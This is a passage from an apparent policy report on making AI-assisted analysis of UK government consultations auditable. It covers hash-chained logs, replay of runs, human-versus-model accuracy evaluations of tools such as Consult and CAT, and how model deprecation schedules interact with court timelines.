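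The checkpoint also helps to locate a fault. If a respondent's objection is on the list but the count looks too low, the inspector should check the mapping. If the objection isn't on the list, the inspector has to check the draft themes to see whether the model missed it or officials removed it. Only because somebody had kept the model's long list could the Scottish evaluators trace most of the "Other" points to it.

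For each approval, Ojewale and colleagues would record who made the decision, why, what it applies to and under what conditions, with references to supporting documents. For a theme list, that means saving the draft, the approved version and the reason for every merge or deletion. If officials change the list after mapping has begun, they should save it as a new version, and each label should include the number of the version that produced it.

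Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026) worked this way in *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, a review of climate research. The task resembles a consultation because Claude Opus screened 3,035 records and then extracted evidence from 577 papers, and people corrected the results. The reviewers made 959 decisions about the extracted evidence, and in 627 of them (65%) they modified or rejected the model's work.

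An early prompt in that project counted too many papers as evidence of a feedback effect. The team wrote a new version, ran the affected papers again and kept the old results beside the new ones. But the most serious unnoticed error was a person's miscalculation of a summary statistic, which took months to find. The team could trace it because they had saved every intermediate state. They also built a web page for reviewers who didn't know how to use version-control software, so that nobody had to make corrections outside the record. Consultation teams would need something similar, because few policy officials will write log entries by hand.

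### Protecting the log with a hash chain

A respondent who distrusts the department has little reason to trust a log that the department can edit. A hash chain makes later edits detectable. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i-1} || entry_i)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, || joins two pieces of text end to end, and h_0 is an agreed starting value. *VCT* (2026), which proposes verifiable transcripts for conversations with language models, traces secure logs of this kind to the cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey. Their design, from the late 1990s, also changed the secret key as the log grew, so that an intruder who broke in later could not forge earlier entries.

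Take a log with three entries. The hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones, which have 64 characters in SHA-256.

| Entry | Content | Original hash | Hash if someone changes entry 2 to "no theme" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officials approve theme list, version 3 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Model labels answer 1482 "cost" | b09a | e3f7 |
| 3 | Reviewer 4 adds "travel" to answer 1482 | 52d4 | 1a88 |

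The department publishes the last hash, 52d4. Months later, somebody changes entry 2 to hide that the model had identified the point about cost. The hash of entry 2 changes from b09a to e3f7. Entry 3 is unchanged, but its hash depends on the hash of entry 2 and so changes from 52d4 to 1a88. An inspector who recomputes the chain gets 1a88, compares it with the published 52d4 and knows that somebody has altered the log. If the intermediate hashes are still in the file, the inspector can also find the entry where the mismatch starts.

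Publishing the last hash is essential. *AuditWeave* (2026), a tool that links each result to the data and steps behind it, states that one file and a checking routine are enough to detect tampering. That is true if someone edits an entry without recomputing the later hashes. But a person who controls the whole log can change entry 2 and recompute every later hash, and the new chain will pass the check. The documentation for *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for biological design tools, is more open about this weakness and also notes that cutting entries off the end leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. Ojewale and colleagues claim that replaying the chain would reveal missing entries as well as altered ones, but for entries missing from the end, this is true only if someone outside holds the last hash or the number of entries.

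A department could print the hash and the count in its consultation report, but by then it will have had sole control of the log for weeks or months. It would do better to send them to an outside body as soon as mapping finishes, and again when the reviewers have finished their edits. It could also send a hash of the approved theme list before mapping starts, so that an inspector could be sure officials didn't adjust the themes after seeing the counts for each.

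Even a chain with a published hash proves only that nobody has changed the log since publication, not that the entries were true or complete when the department wrote them. A team could run the analysis five times, pick the result it preferred and build a flawless chain for that run alone. The provider's bill offers a partial check. A run of 700 calls at 5,000 tokens each uses 3.5 million tokens, so the department would need to explain a bill for 17 million tokens. This check works best if the consultation has its own deployment, so that the bill doesn't include other projects' usage.

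The chain also can't prove that the provider ran the model it named. It only preserves the model name that the provider stated in each reply. A signature from the provider on each reply would show that the reply was genuine, but not which weights had produced it. A department that needs to be certain which weights were used has to run the model itself. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing how well language models forecast events, makes the related point that matching hashes identify the saved files but don't guarantee that anyone can query the model again in the same state.

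Some systems log hashes of prompts and replies instead of the text. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents the authors' tool, which uses language models to look for hazards in engineering designs such as car brakes. Its run manifest contains the software version, the model, the temperature, the seed, the exact command that started the run, and hashes of the main input files. A separate log has a line for every model call, with the time, token counts, any error, and hashes of the prompt and the reply. By default, the tool doesn't save the prompts and replies themselves, to limit how much sensitive data it holds.

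With a hash-only log, a reviewer can confirm that a text somebody else kept is the right one. If nobody kept the text, the hash is useless, because there is no practical way to turn it back into a prompt. Tetteh and colleagues write that a reviewer can "replay" any of their results from one recorded command, but that command reruns the models, and they accept that the output may differ. For a consultation, a hash-only log would make a reasonable public companion to a full private log, but a poor substitute for one.

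Their tool also won't produce a PDF report while its automatic checks are finding errors, unless the engineer writes a justification, which goes into the manifest. A consultation tool could usefully copy this by blocking the export of final counts until every answer has either a set of labels or a recorded failure.

### What ThemeFinder publishes and can log

i.AI publishes the templates, the code and a hash for each file. The download page for *ThemeFinder* release 0.8.2 also links each file to an entry in Sigstore, a public log of software signatures that i.AI doesn't control. If i.AI quietly replaced the file, its hash would no longer match the entry. A department could protect the log of a consultation in much the same way.

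Records of individual runs are weaker. According to the description of release 0.8.2, the main function outputs the results of intermediate steps, but the code published in the *API reference* doesn't return the draft themes from generation or condensation. A team that relied on the description would find out only after the run that it hadn't saved the long list, which proved so useful in Scotland. To keep the list, the team would have to run the stages one at a time and save each output, or switch on logging.

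The current code lets users attach a logging tool to every stage. *Internal i.AI contributors to ThemeFinder* gives instructions for one called Langfuse, which records the inputs, outputs, model name and cost of each call and can group all the calls from one run. This log covers much of the table above, including the rendered prompts. But officials correct labels in the Consult application after ThemeFinder has finished, so a log of model calls can't include their edits. Somebody has to join the log to the record of edits, which they can do using the response identifiers.

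A department that uses Consult should therefore ask i.AI, before the run, whether logging is on, who will hold the log and for how long. If logging is off during the run, nobody can recover the prompts afterwards.

### Replaying the run

To replay a run, a program reads the raw outputs, extracts the labels, applies the human edits in order and adds up the results. For example, the model might have assigned the cost theme to 398 answers, and reviewers might have added it to 21 and removed it from 7, which gives the published total of 412. The inspector then knows that the figure follows from the record and how much of it depends on the reviewers.

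Nakajima had GPT-4.1, often in the role of one of 16 invented people, play repeated games in which two players choose whether to cooperate, and archived every request, rendered prompt and reply. A public package now verifies 4,916 runs without calling a model, so it will work just as well after OpenAI withdraws GPT-4.1. It reproduces 4,896 of the runs byte for byte and can recompute the other 20, which used simple fixed rules.

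*ResidualAuth* (2026), a study of the permissions that AI agents hold, adds a test that consultation teams could copy. It ran a fixed version of the marking program on 1,952 archived runs and got the same results. It then repeated the analysis with the input folders in a different order and a different seed for one of the programming language's internal functions, and the 13 main result files were identical. If reordering the saved files changed a department's totals, the counting code would have a bug, which the department could find before publication.

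How much of the original run an inspector can replay depends on what the team kept. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) is published with enough data for readers to check its counts and tables, but without the raw prompts and responses, and the paper acknowledges that this makes an exact replay impossible. Similarly, if a consultation report were backed only by a spreadsheet of final labels, readers could check the totals but would have to take the labels on trust.

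Replay is sometimes more useful than a rerun because the inspector can analyse the original outputs in a new way. If a campaign group had given 90 people the same paragraph, an inspector could recount the cost theme, treating those answers as one. Li and colleagues call their archived outputs "the definitive record of each run" because the hosted model might word its replies differently if they asked again. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) repeatedly fed a model its own output. In the main setting, two runs from the same starting text ended in different places about 35% of the time through chance alone. A rerun of such a process may reveal little about a particular run, and Kaplanski has published the outputs of each one.

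Nakajima's study also shows how a good record can help correct a mistake. One invented person had cooperated 33% of the time when the game was unlikely to continue and 75% when it probably would, and the original analysis counted this as a finding. Outside reviewers noticed that the analysis had searched many combinations of person and wording for such a result without correcting for the number of searches. Nakajima reanalysed the archive without making any new calls to the model and downgraded the finding to something worth testing again. The reviewers found the flaw by examining the method. A replay could not have exposed it, because the program reproduced the same error each time.

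## The case for checking the result instead of repeating the run

A rerun compares one set of machine labels with another, and a replay confirms that the totals follow from the record. Neither requires anyone to read the responses. Another view is that a public body's main duty is to have officials read enough responses to be confident in the theme list, measure how often the labels are wrong, and publish what they find.

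The law fits this view well. A department that can show its summary was accurate has largely met the last Gunning principle, conscientious consideration, whether or not anyone can rerun its software. Exam boards face a similar problem. They can't recreate an examiner's frame of mind when marking a script, so a senior examiner re-marks a sample and the board acts on any differences.

Checks on the result can also show whether the software misreads some people more than others, which a prompt log cannot. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports such a test on 3,612 answers, which found no consistent gap by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or first language. The respondents all came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and only 11 were 70 or over, so the result may not hold for the people most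 likely to struggle with an online form.

### How much people disagree

Manual analysis doesn't produce the same labels every time. In DSIT's 2024 test, the two advisers chose the same themes 62% of the time, although both had worked on the original consultation. The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales, had two groups of experts label the same responses. They agreed 55% of the time, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Replacing a department's coders halfway through an old consultation would have changed the labels on something like four answers in ten. Nobody thought this made the old consultations unlawful, so it seems odd to insist that a machine give identical labels every time.

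This is the best argument for checking results, but it doesn't justify accepting as many errors from a model as from people. Ten coders make different mistakes, some of which cancel out in the totals, while a single model tends to make the same mistake throughout. If it codes "can't afford the bus" as transport and not cost, it will probably do the same with similar responses, and the count for cost will be too low however many people responded.

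### How CAT produces themes and labels

The Department for Transport built CAT with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, using Google's Gemini models. The department has used the tool on about 200,000 responses in four live exercises.

CAT generates themes by calling a model several times, and the department describes each call as a separate "analyst". Each analyst receives the same responses, split into batches, in a new random order because a model's output can depend on where a response appears in the prompt. Further model calls merge the analysts' overlapping lists into one, with a title and description for each theme. CAT also lists "golden insights", the department's term for points that only a few people made but that may matter for policy.

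Shuffling the responses makes the themes depend less on how somebody sorted the spreadsheet. It also makes an exact rerun harder, but a department that cares most about accuracy may reasonably accept that.

Officials then read a random sample of responses and correct the list, adding a comment to justify each theme they approve. The department gives them a calculator for choosing the sample size. In its example, 15 themes each appear in at least 5% of 5,000 responses, and the calculator recommends reading 120 to be 95% confident of seeing every theme at least once. A back-of-envelope calculation gives much the same answer. A theme found in 5% of responses is absent from a random sample of n with probability 0.95^n, so all 15 appear with probability of about

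(1 − 0.95^n)^15

which reaches 95% at n = 111.

A sample is more likely to miss rarer views. If 1% of respondents make a point, there is a 30% chance that a sample of 120 includes none of them. Questions in the department's consultation on driving test bookings drew an average of 25,600 answers, of which 1% is 256 people. If the sample missed the point, officials would have to rely on the model to have listed it. The department advises reading more responses if new themes keep appearing, but users reported that reading took an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses.

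For theme mapping, several models label each answer, and CAT keeps a theme only if more than half of them choose it. The Department for Transport makes human checks of these labels optional. It prefers officials to spend their time on the themes, because people choose whether to respond to a consultation and the percentages therefore don't describe the public. Its guidance recommends phrases such as "a dominant view" over exact figures. This is sensible, but less useful when two themes are almost equally common and a minister wants to know which concern more people raised.

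### How CAT compared with people

The department tested CAT in blind tests, where people analysed the responses without seeing the tool's output, and in live pilots, where officials started from the tool's output and changed what they disagreed with. Recall is the share of the human themes or labels that CAT also produced, and precision is the share of CAT's themes or labels that matched the human ones.

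| What the department compared | How people worked | Amount of data | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themes | Blind | 165 human themes, 11 questions | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Themes | Edited CAT's list | 480 approved themes, 32 questions | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Labels | Blind | 9,098 answers, 11 questions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Labels | Edited CAT's labels | 720 answers, 7 questions | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

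The blind figures for themes are averages over five runs because the output varied between runs. On average, CAT found 124 of the 165 human themes. Recall ranged from 0.57 to 0.85 across questions. Another language model decided which themes matched, with an F1 score of 0.8 against human decisions, so some of the 41 apparent misses may be matching errors.

Half of CAT's themes matched nothing on the human lists. People may have overlooked those themes or thought them too minor to include, or the model may have made them up. The department didn't separate these explanations. Searching the responses for each unmatched theme could do so, and would be worth the effort because it matters whether the tool finds themes people miss or invents them.

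For labels, 93% raw agreement in the blind tests sounds better than it is. If an answer mentions two of 22 possible themes, a coder who assigns nothing at all still agrees about the other 20, or 91%. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If two coders each assigned a theme to a random tenth of the answers, they would agree on 82% of the answers by chance. An observed agreement of 92% would then give a kappa of (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

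The department used kappa to compare CAT with individual coders. Crowd-workers labelled the answers to eight of the questions, and on all eight CAT agreed with the workers slightly more than they agreed with one another (0.37–0.56 against 0.34–0.54). Two of the department's own researchers independently labelled 50 answers to another question, and they agreed with each other clearly more than CAT agreed with the human labels (0.77 against 0.60). Fifty answers is a small sample, but the researchers are closer than the crowd-workers to the people CAT would replace, so the evidence that it performs like a human expert is weaker than the number of answers suggests.

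The blind test of labels also gave CAT the human list of themes, so its F1 of 0.75 does not account for themes the tool would have missed. In 2024, Francis and colleagues, some of whom also built CAT, tested this harder case. They had a model label answers with its own themes, then compared those labels with ones based on human themes. The best F1 was 0.45, as the department acknowledges.

Human review of the themes is supposed to close this gap, and the department writes that it raises the chance of capturing every main theme to nearly 100%. The pilots can't confirm this because the approved list served as the correct answer, so a theme that both CAT and the officials missed did not count as an error.

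CAT's confidence intervals don't cover such errors either. The software draws 1,000 random resamples of the labelled answers and recalculates how common each theme is. For a theme that CAT assigned to 10% of 25,600 answers, the interval would run from about 9.6% to 10.4%. The interval shows how much the figure might change with different respondents, but it assumes the labels are right. In the blind tests, recall of 0.90 and precision of 0.71 imply, very roughly, that CAT assigned a quarter more labels than people did. A theme that people would have found in 8% of answers could therefore appear as 10%, with an interval that excludes 8%.

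### Why editing may raise the score

The F1 of 0.93 for edited labels is the most favourable figure in the evaluation, but anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a given starting point, may have inflated it. A reviewer who sees two themes already ticked needs a reason to remove one, and must search a list of perhaps 16 to add one the model left out. Many labels are borderline, and it is easiest to leave a tick in place if it is defensible.

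Suppose a tool labels 100 consultation answers, and 70 of the labels are clearly right, 5 are clearly wrong and 25 are debatable. An official who labels the same answers without seeing the tool's labels might match it on half of the debatable ones, for total agreement of 82 or 83. An official who reviews the tool's labels and accepts every debatable one would agree on 95. Agreement is higher in the second case, even though the tool's labels are the same, because the reviewer only has to find a label acceptable, not choose it independently.

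Agreement between the two researchers who labelled the 50 answers hints at how strong the effect can be. They labelled the answers to that question separately, and their kappa was 0.77. For two other questions from the same exercise, each researcher labelled all the answers to one question and then reviewed a tenth of the other's labels, and the agreement score was 0.99. Those questions may have been easier, but such a large rise in agreement between experienced colleagues suggests that reviewing finished labels is a weak test of them.

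Anchoring probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 0.75 and 0.93. The two tests used different questions, and the department had upgraded the model before some of the live work. The department could measure the effect of anchoring by randomly assigning officials to label the same set of answers from scratch or to edit CAT's labels.

### The Consult results

The Incubator for AI has published four evaluations of Consult, all on live consultations or calls for evidence. The table gives the main results for three of them and for DSIT's earlier test on old responses.

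| Exercise | Consult against people | People against each other |
|---|---|---|
| DSIT test, 2024 | 62% agreement with the senior adviser | 70–73% with the senior adviser; 62% between advisers |
| Scottish Government, 2025 | F1 0.76 | No second reviewer; F1 0.81 in an earlier evaluation |
| Independent Water Commission, 2025 | F1 0.79 and 0.82 | F1 0.74 |
| Department for Work and Pensions, 2025 | F1 0.816 | F1 0.710 |

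Some of the apparent steady progress in these results, from a tool that did worse than people to one that does better, may come from differences in how the comparisons were made. DSIT judged the tool and both advisers against the senior adviser's labels, whereas the Scottish and Work and Pensions reviewers edited Consult's own labels.

The Incubator for AI concludes from the Work and Pensions trial that Consult was closer to the reviewers than the reviewers were to each other. That gap could appear even if Consult were no better than a person, because two people who edit the same draft tend to end up further from each other than from the draft. A single reviewer kept Consult's labels for 73% of answers. If two reviewers each did so independently, both would keep them for only 53%, and they would match on the rest only where they made the same change. The two comparisons also used different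 sets of answers, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between the first comparison and the second.

The trial's results on campaign responses, which people had sent through a third-party website, are stranger. When two reviewers checked Consult's labels, F1 was about 0.46 and 0.42 between Consult and the reviewers, and 0.48 between the reviewers. In a second round with one reviewer per answer, Consult scored 0.86. The Incubator for AI calls the results encouraging but doesn't explain the jump. A score that can almost double between two rounds of the same exercise reflects much more than the quality of the labels.

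Campaigns can dominate a consultation. The Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 came through campaigns. The Commission used Consult for open-text answers that followed its questionnaire, including those from two campaigns, and tested the tool on a sample. Policy experts separately read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and other organisations. This was a good use of their time because such documents contain much of the detailed evidence and fit badly into a list of themes.

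The UK government also reports that Consult agreed with one or both of the Commission's expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it had two chances to match. If agreement means identical themes, Consult could match both groups only when they matched each other, which was 55% of the time. Its average agreement with a single group was therefore at most (83 + 55) / 2, or 69%. That is still a good result, and the F1 scores are consistent with it.

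Experts spent 22 hours checking the Commission's results, enough time to check about 3,400 answers at the Scottish reviewers' median of 23 seconds each. Officials read in full all of the roughly 800 responses to DSIT's call for evidence on digital inclusion, according to the UK government's *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* (2025). "Human review" can therefore mean anything from reading every response to checking a small fraction, and a department that relies on it should publish how many answers people read.

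Defenders of Consult often point out that its errors hardly change the order of the themes. This is mostly true. In the Work and Pensions trial, the more common themes moved by half a place on average when reviewers corrected the labels. But in the Scottish figures from Makinson and colleagues, the most common theme on one question changed:

| Theme on question 2 | Consult's count | Count after review |
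|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 329 |

Makinson and colleagues chose this question as an illustration and note that the top three themes were the same before and after the human check. But without the check, a minister who asked for the public's main concern would have got a different answer. On two other questions, one theme moved five places.

### What CAT calls an audit trail

At each stage of theme generation, CAT's model writes a comment for users to justify creating a theme or merging several into one. The Department for Transport calls these comments an audit trail. Consult similarly gives a reason for each label.

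Officials can use these comments as pointers to possible mistakes. Suppose CAT merges "bus fares" and "parking charges" into "affordability", with the comment that both are about the cost of travel. An official who goes back to the responses may find that the people who mentioned parking wanted higher charges, so the merge was a mistake.

The comment doesn't prove how the merge came about. A model writes a justification like any other text, by producing likely tokens, and a sensible justification is likely whether or not it matches what led to the merge. If the model writes the comment after it outputs its decision, the comment can't have influenced that decision. To find out whether the words "can't afford the bus" led to a cost label, an inspector would have to delete them and run the mapping again, which requires a working model. DSIT lists the opacity of the model's decision-making among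 Consult's risks, even though Consult supplies reasons.

The model also writes no comment on a theme it never proposed, and a missing theme is the error officials most need help with. A fluent explanation next to each label might even make anchoring worse by giving a busy reviewer another reason to leave the label alone.

People also give reasons after the fact that may not be the real ones, but a court can question an official and compare the answers with emails and meeting notes. For a model, the closest thing to independent evidence is the record of its inputs and outputs. CAT provides some of this record. Users can trace each final theme back to the initial themes that went into it, and they told the department they liked this.

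The model's confidence did not help the department spot wrong labels, as it had hoped. Each label was a yes-or-no answer, and the team examined the probability the model had given to the word it chose. The model was almost certain every time, even when reviewers thought it was wrong, so logging these probabilities may not help a team find close calls. Disagreement among CAT's several models, which the department suggests using to pick out answers for a person to read, might work better.

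### Which version a score belongs to

An accuracy score describes the model and prompts that the evaluators tested. The Department for Transport found that slightly changing the prompts affected the results. Each time it changed or upgraded the model while developing CAT, it had to rework the prompts and evaluate the tool again.

The published evaluation nevertheless identifies the models only as the Gemini family. The department thinks model upgrades and other improvements probably explain why CAT did better in two of its four live pilots, so the overall F1 of 0.90 for themes averages results from different versions of the tool. A reader can't tell which version the next consultation will get, or whether any of the published scores apply to it. The Scottish and Work and Pensions evaluations of Consult don't name a model. Anyone who defends an analysis by citing an earlier accuracy score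 therefore needs a record of the snapshot and prompts used in both the test and the live run.

Departments can reduce this dependence by checking the results of each consultation. After the mapping, officials could draw 400 answers at random for each question, label them without seeing the tool's output, and compare the two sets of labels. The score would describe that run, whichever model the provider had supplied. In DSIT's test, people spent six hours on a sample of 600 answers, so 400 should take less than a day. If the tool agreed with the officials on 75% of answers, the margin of error would be about four percentage points.

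Scores for individual themes would be much less certain, because a theme found in 5% of answers would turn up only about 20 times in the sample. For common themes, though, officials could use the sample to correct the published count:

corrected count = tool's count × precision / recall

If the tool assigned a theme to 500 answers with a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.90, the corrected count would be about 394. Neither a rerun nor a replay could provide this correction.

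The Work and Pensions trial included a smaller check of this kind. The team had generated the themes before the consultation closed, so afterwards they had reviewers check Consult's labels on 200 answers to each question in case the later responses were different. The F1 score was 0.849. The reviewers could see Consult's labels, so a blind check would have been stricter.

Respondents can do some of the checking. MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) describes a tool that Greater Cambridge's planning service uses to summarise each comment as someone submits it. Respondents can correct the summary before it goes to the councils. They are best placed to notice a misreading, but some may approve a poor summary because they are in a hurry, and none can see whether the software later counts their point under the right theme.

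A fresh check still needs a record. If the tool scores badly and officials improve a prompt and run the mapping again, the first score applies only to the discarded labels. They would need to compare the new labels with a new blind sample, because they adjusted the prompt to suit the old sample. The published score should therefore come with the snapshot, the prompts and a hash of the label file that officials checked.

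## How long a pinned model stays available and unchanged

A snapshot's identifier shows which model a test score belongs to, but nobody can rerun the analysis once the provider has shut that snapshot down. Providers routinely retire models, first announcing a shutdown date and calling the model deprecated. A deprecated model still works until that date, but customers should move to another.

Old models take up computing capacity that providers want for new ones. The cost of keeping models available grows roughly in line with their number, according to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). In a 2026 email to customers, reproduced in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI gave better reliability and simpler model selection as its reasons for retiring models, but customers who had spent months adjusting their software to a particular model were not persuaded.

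### Shutdown dates at OpenAI and on Azure

The table sets the dates from OpenAI and the emailed notice beside the schedule that Microsoft had published for Azure by June 2026.

| Snapshot | OpenAI's notice | OpenAI's shutdown | Age at OpenAI's shutdown | Azure retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | About April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 29 months | 1 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | 1 October 2026 |
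| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 26 months | 1 October 2026 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months | 14 October 2026 |
| o3-2025-04-16 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months | 16 October 2026 |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 February 2027 |
| gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 17 months | 15 May 2027 |
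| gpt-5.4-nano-2026-03-17 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 12 months | 18 March 2027 |

Model lifetimes seem to be getting shorter. The GPT-4 snapshot of June 2023 lasted 40 months, and the small GPT-5.4 model will last about 12. Lists of shutdowns exaggerate this trend, because a 2026 model can appear in one only if it was short-lived. The full-sized GPT-5.4 had no shutdown date at OpenAI in mid-November. Azure's dates are better evidence, since Microsoft sets them when it launches a model. Microsoft gave 18 months to GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but only 12 to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

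OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for image models and specialised variants, such as those built for coding. It reserves the right to move faster over safety or compliance concerns. OpenAI gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are general-purpose models, only three months' notice, and has not cited a safety or compliance concern or any other reason. It gave six months' notice for gpt-5.3-codex, a coding variant for which it promises only three, but a department can't count on getting the full six months.

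OpenAI emails shutdown notices to customers who are actively using the model, and Microsoft emails those with active deployments, so a consultation team that finished its mapping a year ago and deleted its deployment may not get one. Both companies let a program request the retirement date, so the team could record it in the run manifest during the run. On Azure, the label "Deprecated" is easy to misread, because the programming interface uses it for a model that is no longer available, while the documentation uses it for one that still works.

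Outsiders lose access to a model on Azure earlier than the department does. According to Microsoft's general policy, a model closes to new customers 12 months after launch and retires at 18 months. Microsoft doesn't grant extensions. A subscription counts as an existing customer only if it has already deployed that exact version. A campaign group's expert who opened an account in month 13 therefore couldn't run the model, even if the department still could.

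Little time remains to rerun the analysis of the Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. i.AI used GPT-4o on Azure in early 2025, but the published record doesn't show which of three snapshots it used. Microsoft's policy page lists 31 March 2026 as the date the two older snapshots retire from standard deployments, while its later schedule lists 1 October for all three. If Microsoft kept to either date, Azure no longer runs any of them. OpenAI's own service will run the August and November snapshots until 14 January 2027, but it was due to withdraw the May snapshot in October. An inspector starting in early December 2026 would have about 40 days, would have to guess which snapshot to use, and would need permission to send the responses to OpenAI rather than Microsoft.

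A deployment on Azure's default upgrade setting would have kept working in March. Microsoft says it moved standard deployments of the older GPT-4o snapshots to GPT-5.1, so anyone who then reran the analysis through the same deployment would have got answers from a much newer model.

### Anthropic's and Google's schedules

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a Claude model, according to its *Model deprecations*, and it has lately given little more than that. It announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and withdrew the model on 30 November, 14 months after the date in the model's identifier. It will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days after the notice. For most current models, Anthropic also lists an earliest retirement date, usually a year after release. This date is more useful to a department than the notice period because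 the department knows it before choosing the model. But the dates apply only to services that Anthropic runs, and Amazon sets its own for Bedrock.

Google's Gemini API is the hardest to plan around. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026. From 8 October, 56 days later, requests for that model went automatically to gemini-3.8-flash, and Google announced the change in its release notes that same day. A team that started a 12-week consultation using the model on its release date would have lost access to it before the consultation closed. If the team had generated themes from the early responses, as the Department for Work and Pensions trial did, it would have mapped responses to those themes with a different model without changing its code.

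Google also changes its plans for how long models stay available. On 18 September it restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to past users but told them that the models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's announcements, Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 days later, and requests for it have gone to gemini-3.8-flash since 1 December. Requests for Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October, will also go to another model from 15 December.

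| Service | Notice | What happens to a request after the date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for general models, with recent exceptions | The service rejects it |
| Azure, standard deployments | Date set at launch; email at least 60 days before | A newer model answers, unless the customer chose NoAutoUpgrade |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | The service returns an error |
| Gemini API | 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro | A newer model answers |
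| Google Cloud | New access stops a month before | The service usually returns an error |

Naming an exact model on the Gemini API no longer gives a team the protection from silent replacement that pinning is meant to provide. This directly affects consultations because the Department for Transport built CAT on Gemini models. The extent depends on whether the department uses the Gemini API or Google Cloud, whose rules say that Google withdraws a retired model and don't mention a substitute.

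Customers find the two services confusing. The forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* notes that Google listed no shutdown date for that model on one service and 20 October 2026 on the other. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, another customer had to keep data processing in Canada and could find no newer Gemini model that ran there. Google had told the customer that the old model would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" in October, and the customer asked whether it would stay available in Canada throughout that period. A UK department with a similar rule about where it processes responses could find that the snapshot it needs is available only in regions it cannot use.

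### From consultation to courtroom

In England, a claimant must apply for judicial review promptly and no later than three months after the grounds for the claim arise. For many planning decisions the limit is six weeks. Time usually runs from the decision, which may come months after the consultation closes. A court can extend the time for good reason.

Most snapshots will outlast the deadline for applying for judicial review, but they are less likely to last until the hearing, and less likely still to last until an appeal is decided. In *Moseley*, Haringey Council closed its consultation in November 2012 and adopted its new council tax support scheme in January 2013. The High Court and the Court of Appeal both ruled that February, because the scheme was about to start, but the Supreme Court did not rule until October 2014. In *Eveleigh*, the government closed its survey of disabled people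 in April 2021 and published its strategy in July. The High Court ruled in January 2022 and the Court of Appeal in July 2023, 27 months after the survey closed.

In the timeline below, an imaginary department maps its consultation responses with gpt-5-2025-08-07. The model dates are real, except the date Azure closes the model to new customers, which is calculated from Microsoft's 12-month rule. The timeline assumes nine months from claim to hearing, which is longer than in *Eveleigh* at first instance but not unusual.

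| Date | Consultation and court case | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | | OpenAI releases the snapshot |
| 1 September 2025 | The consultation opens | |
| 24 November 2025 | The consultation closes | |
| Mid-December 2025 | The department maps the themes | |
| 16 February 2026 | The department publishes its decision | |
| 11 May 2026 | A campaign group applies for judicial review | |
| 11 June 2026 | | OpenAI gives notice |
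| 7 August 2026 | | Azure closes the snapshot to new customers |
| 11 December 2026 | | OpenAI shuts the snapshot down |
| 6 February 2027 | | Azure retires the snapshot |
| 15 February 2027 | The High Court hears the case | |
| Summer 2028 | The Court of Appeal rules, if the appeal takes as long as in *Eveleigh* | |

The model misses the hearing by nine days on Azure and by about two months at OpenAI. This department was fairly lucky, because its snapshot was only four months old when it mapped the themes. What matters is how much of the model's life remains at that point:

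remaining life = lifetime − age at mapping

The OpenAI snapshot has a 16-month lifetime and is four months old at the mapping, so it remains available for another 12 months. The hearing comes 14 months after the mapping, two months after the model is withdrawn. If the department had used a year-old snapshot with the same lifetime, it would have had four months left, and the model would have been withdrawn before the campaign group filed its claim.

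The two sides could run the model well before the hearing. In this example, OpenAI's notice comes a month after the claim, leaving them six months to agree on a test. But the claimant's expert would need the responses, with personal details removed, and judges in judicial review seldom see a need for expert evidence. The model might no longer be available by the time a judge ruled on whether to allow any. The department can avoid this problem by rerunning the model when it publishes its decision and saving the outputs, though a claimant would find this less convincing than a test by their own expert.

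Public inquiries usually come much later. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard evidence in autumn 2023 about decisions ministers made in early 2020. None of the snapshots in the first table will stay available for three and a half years. An inquiry that wants to rerun an analysis will almost certainly need a model whose weights the department archived.

### A study that lost ten of its fifteen models

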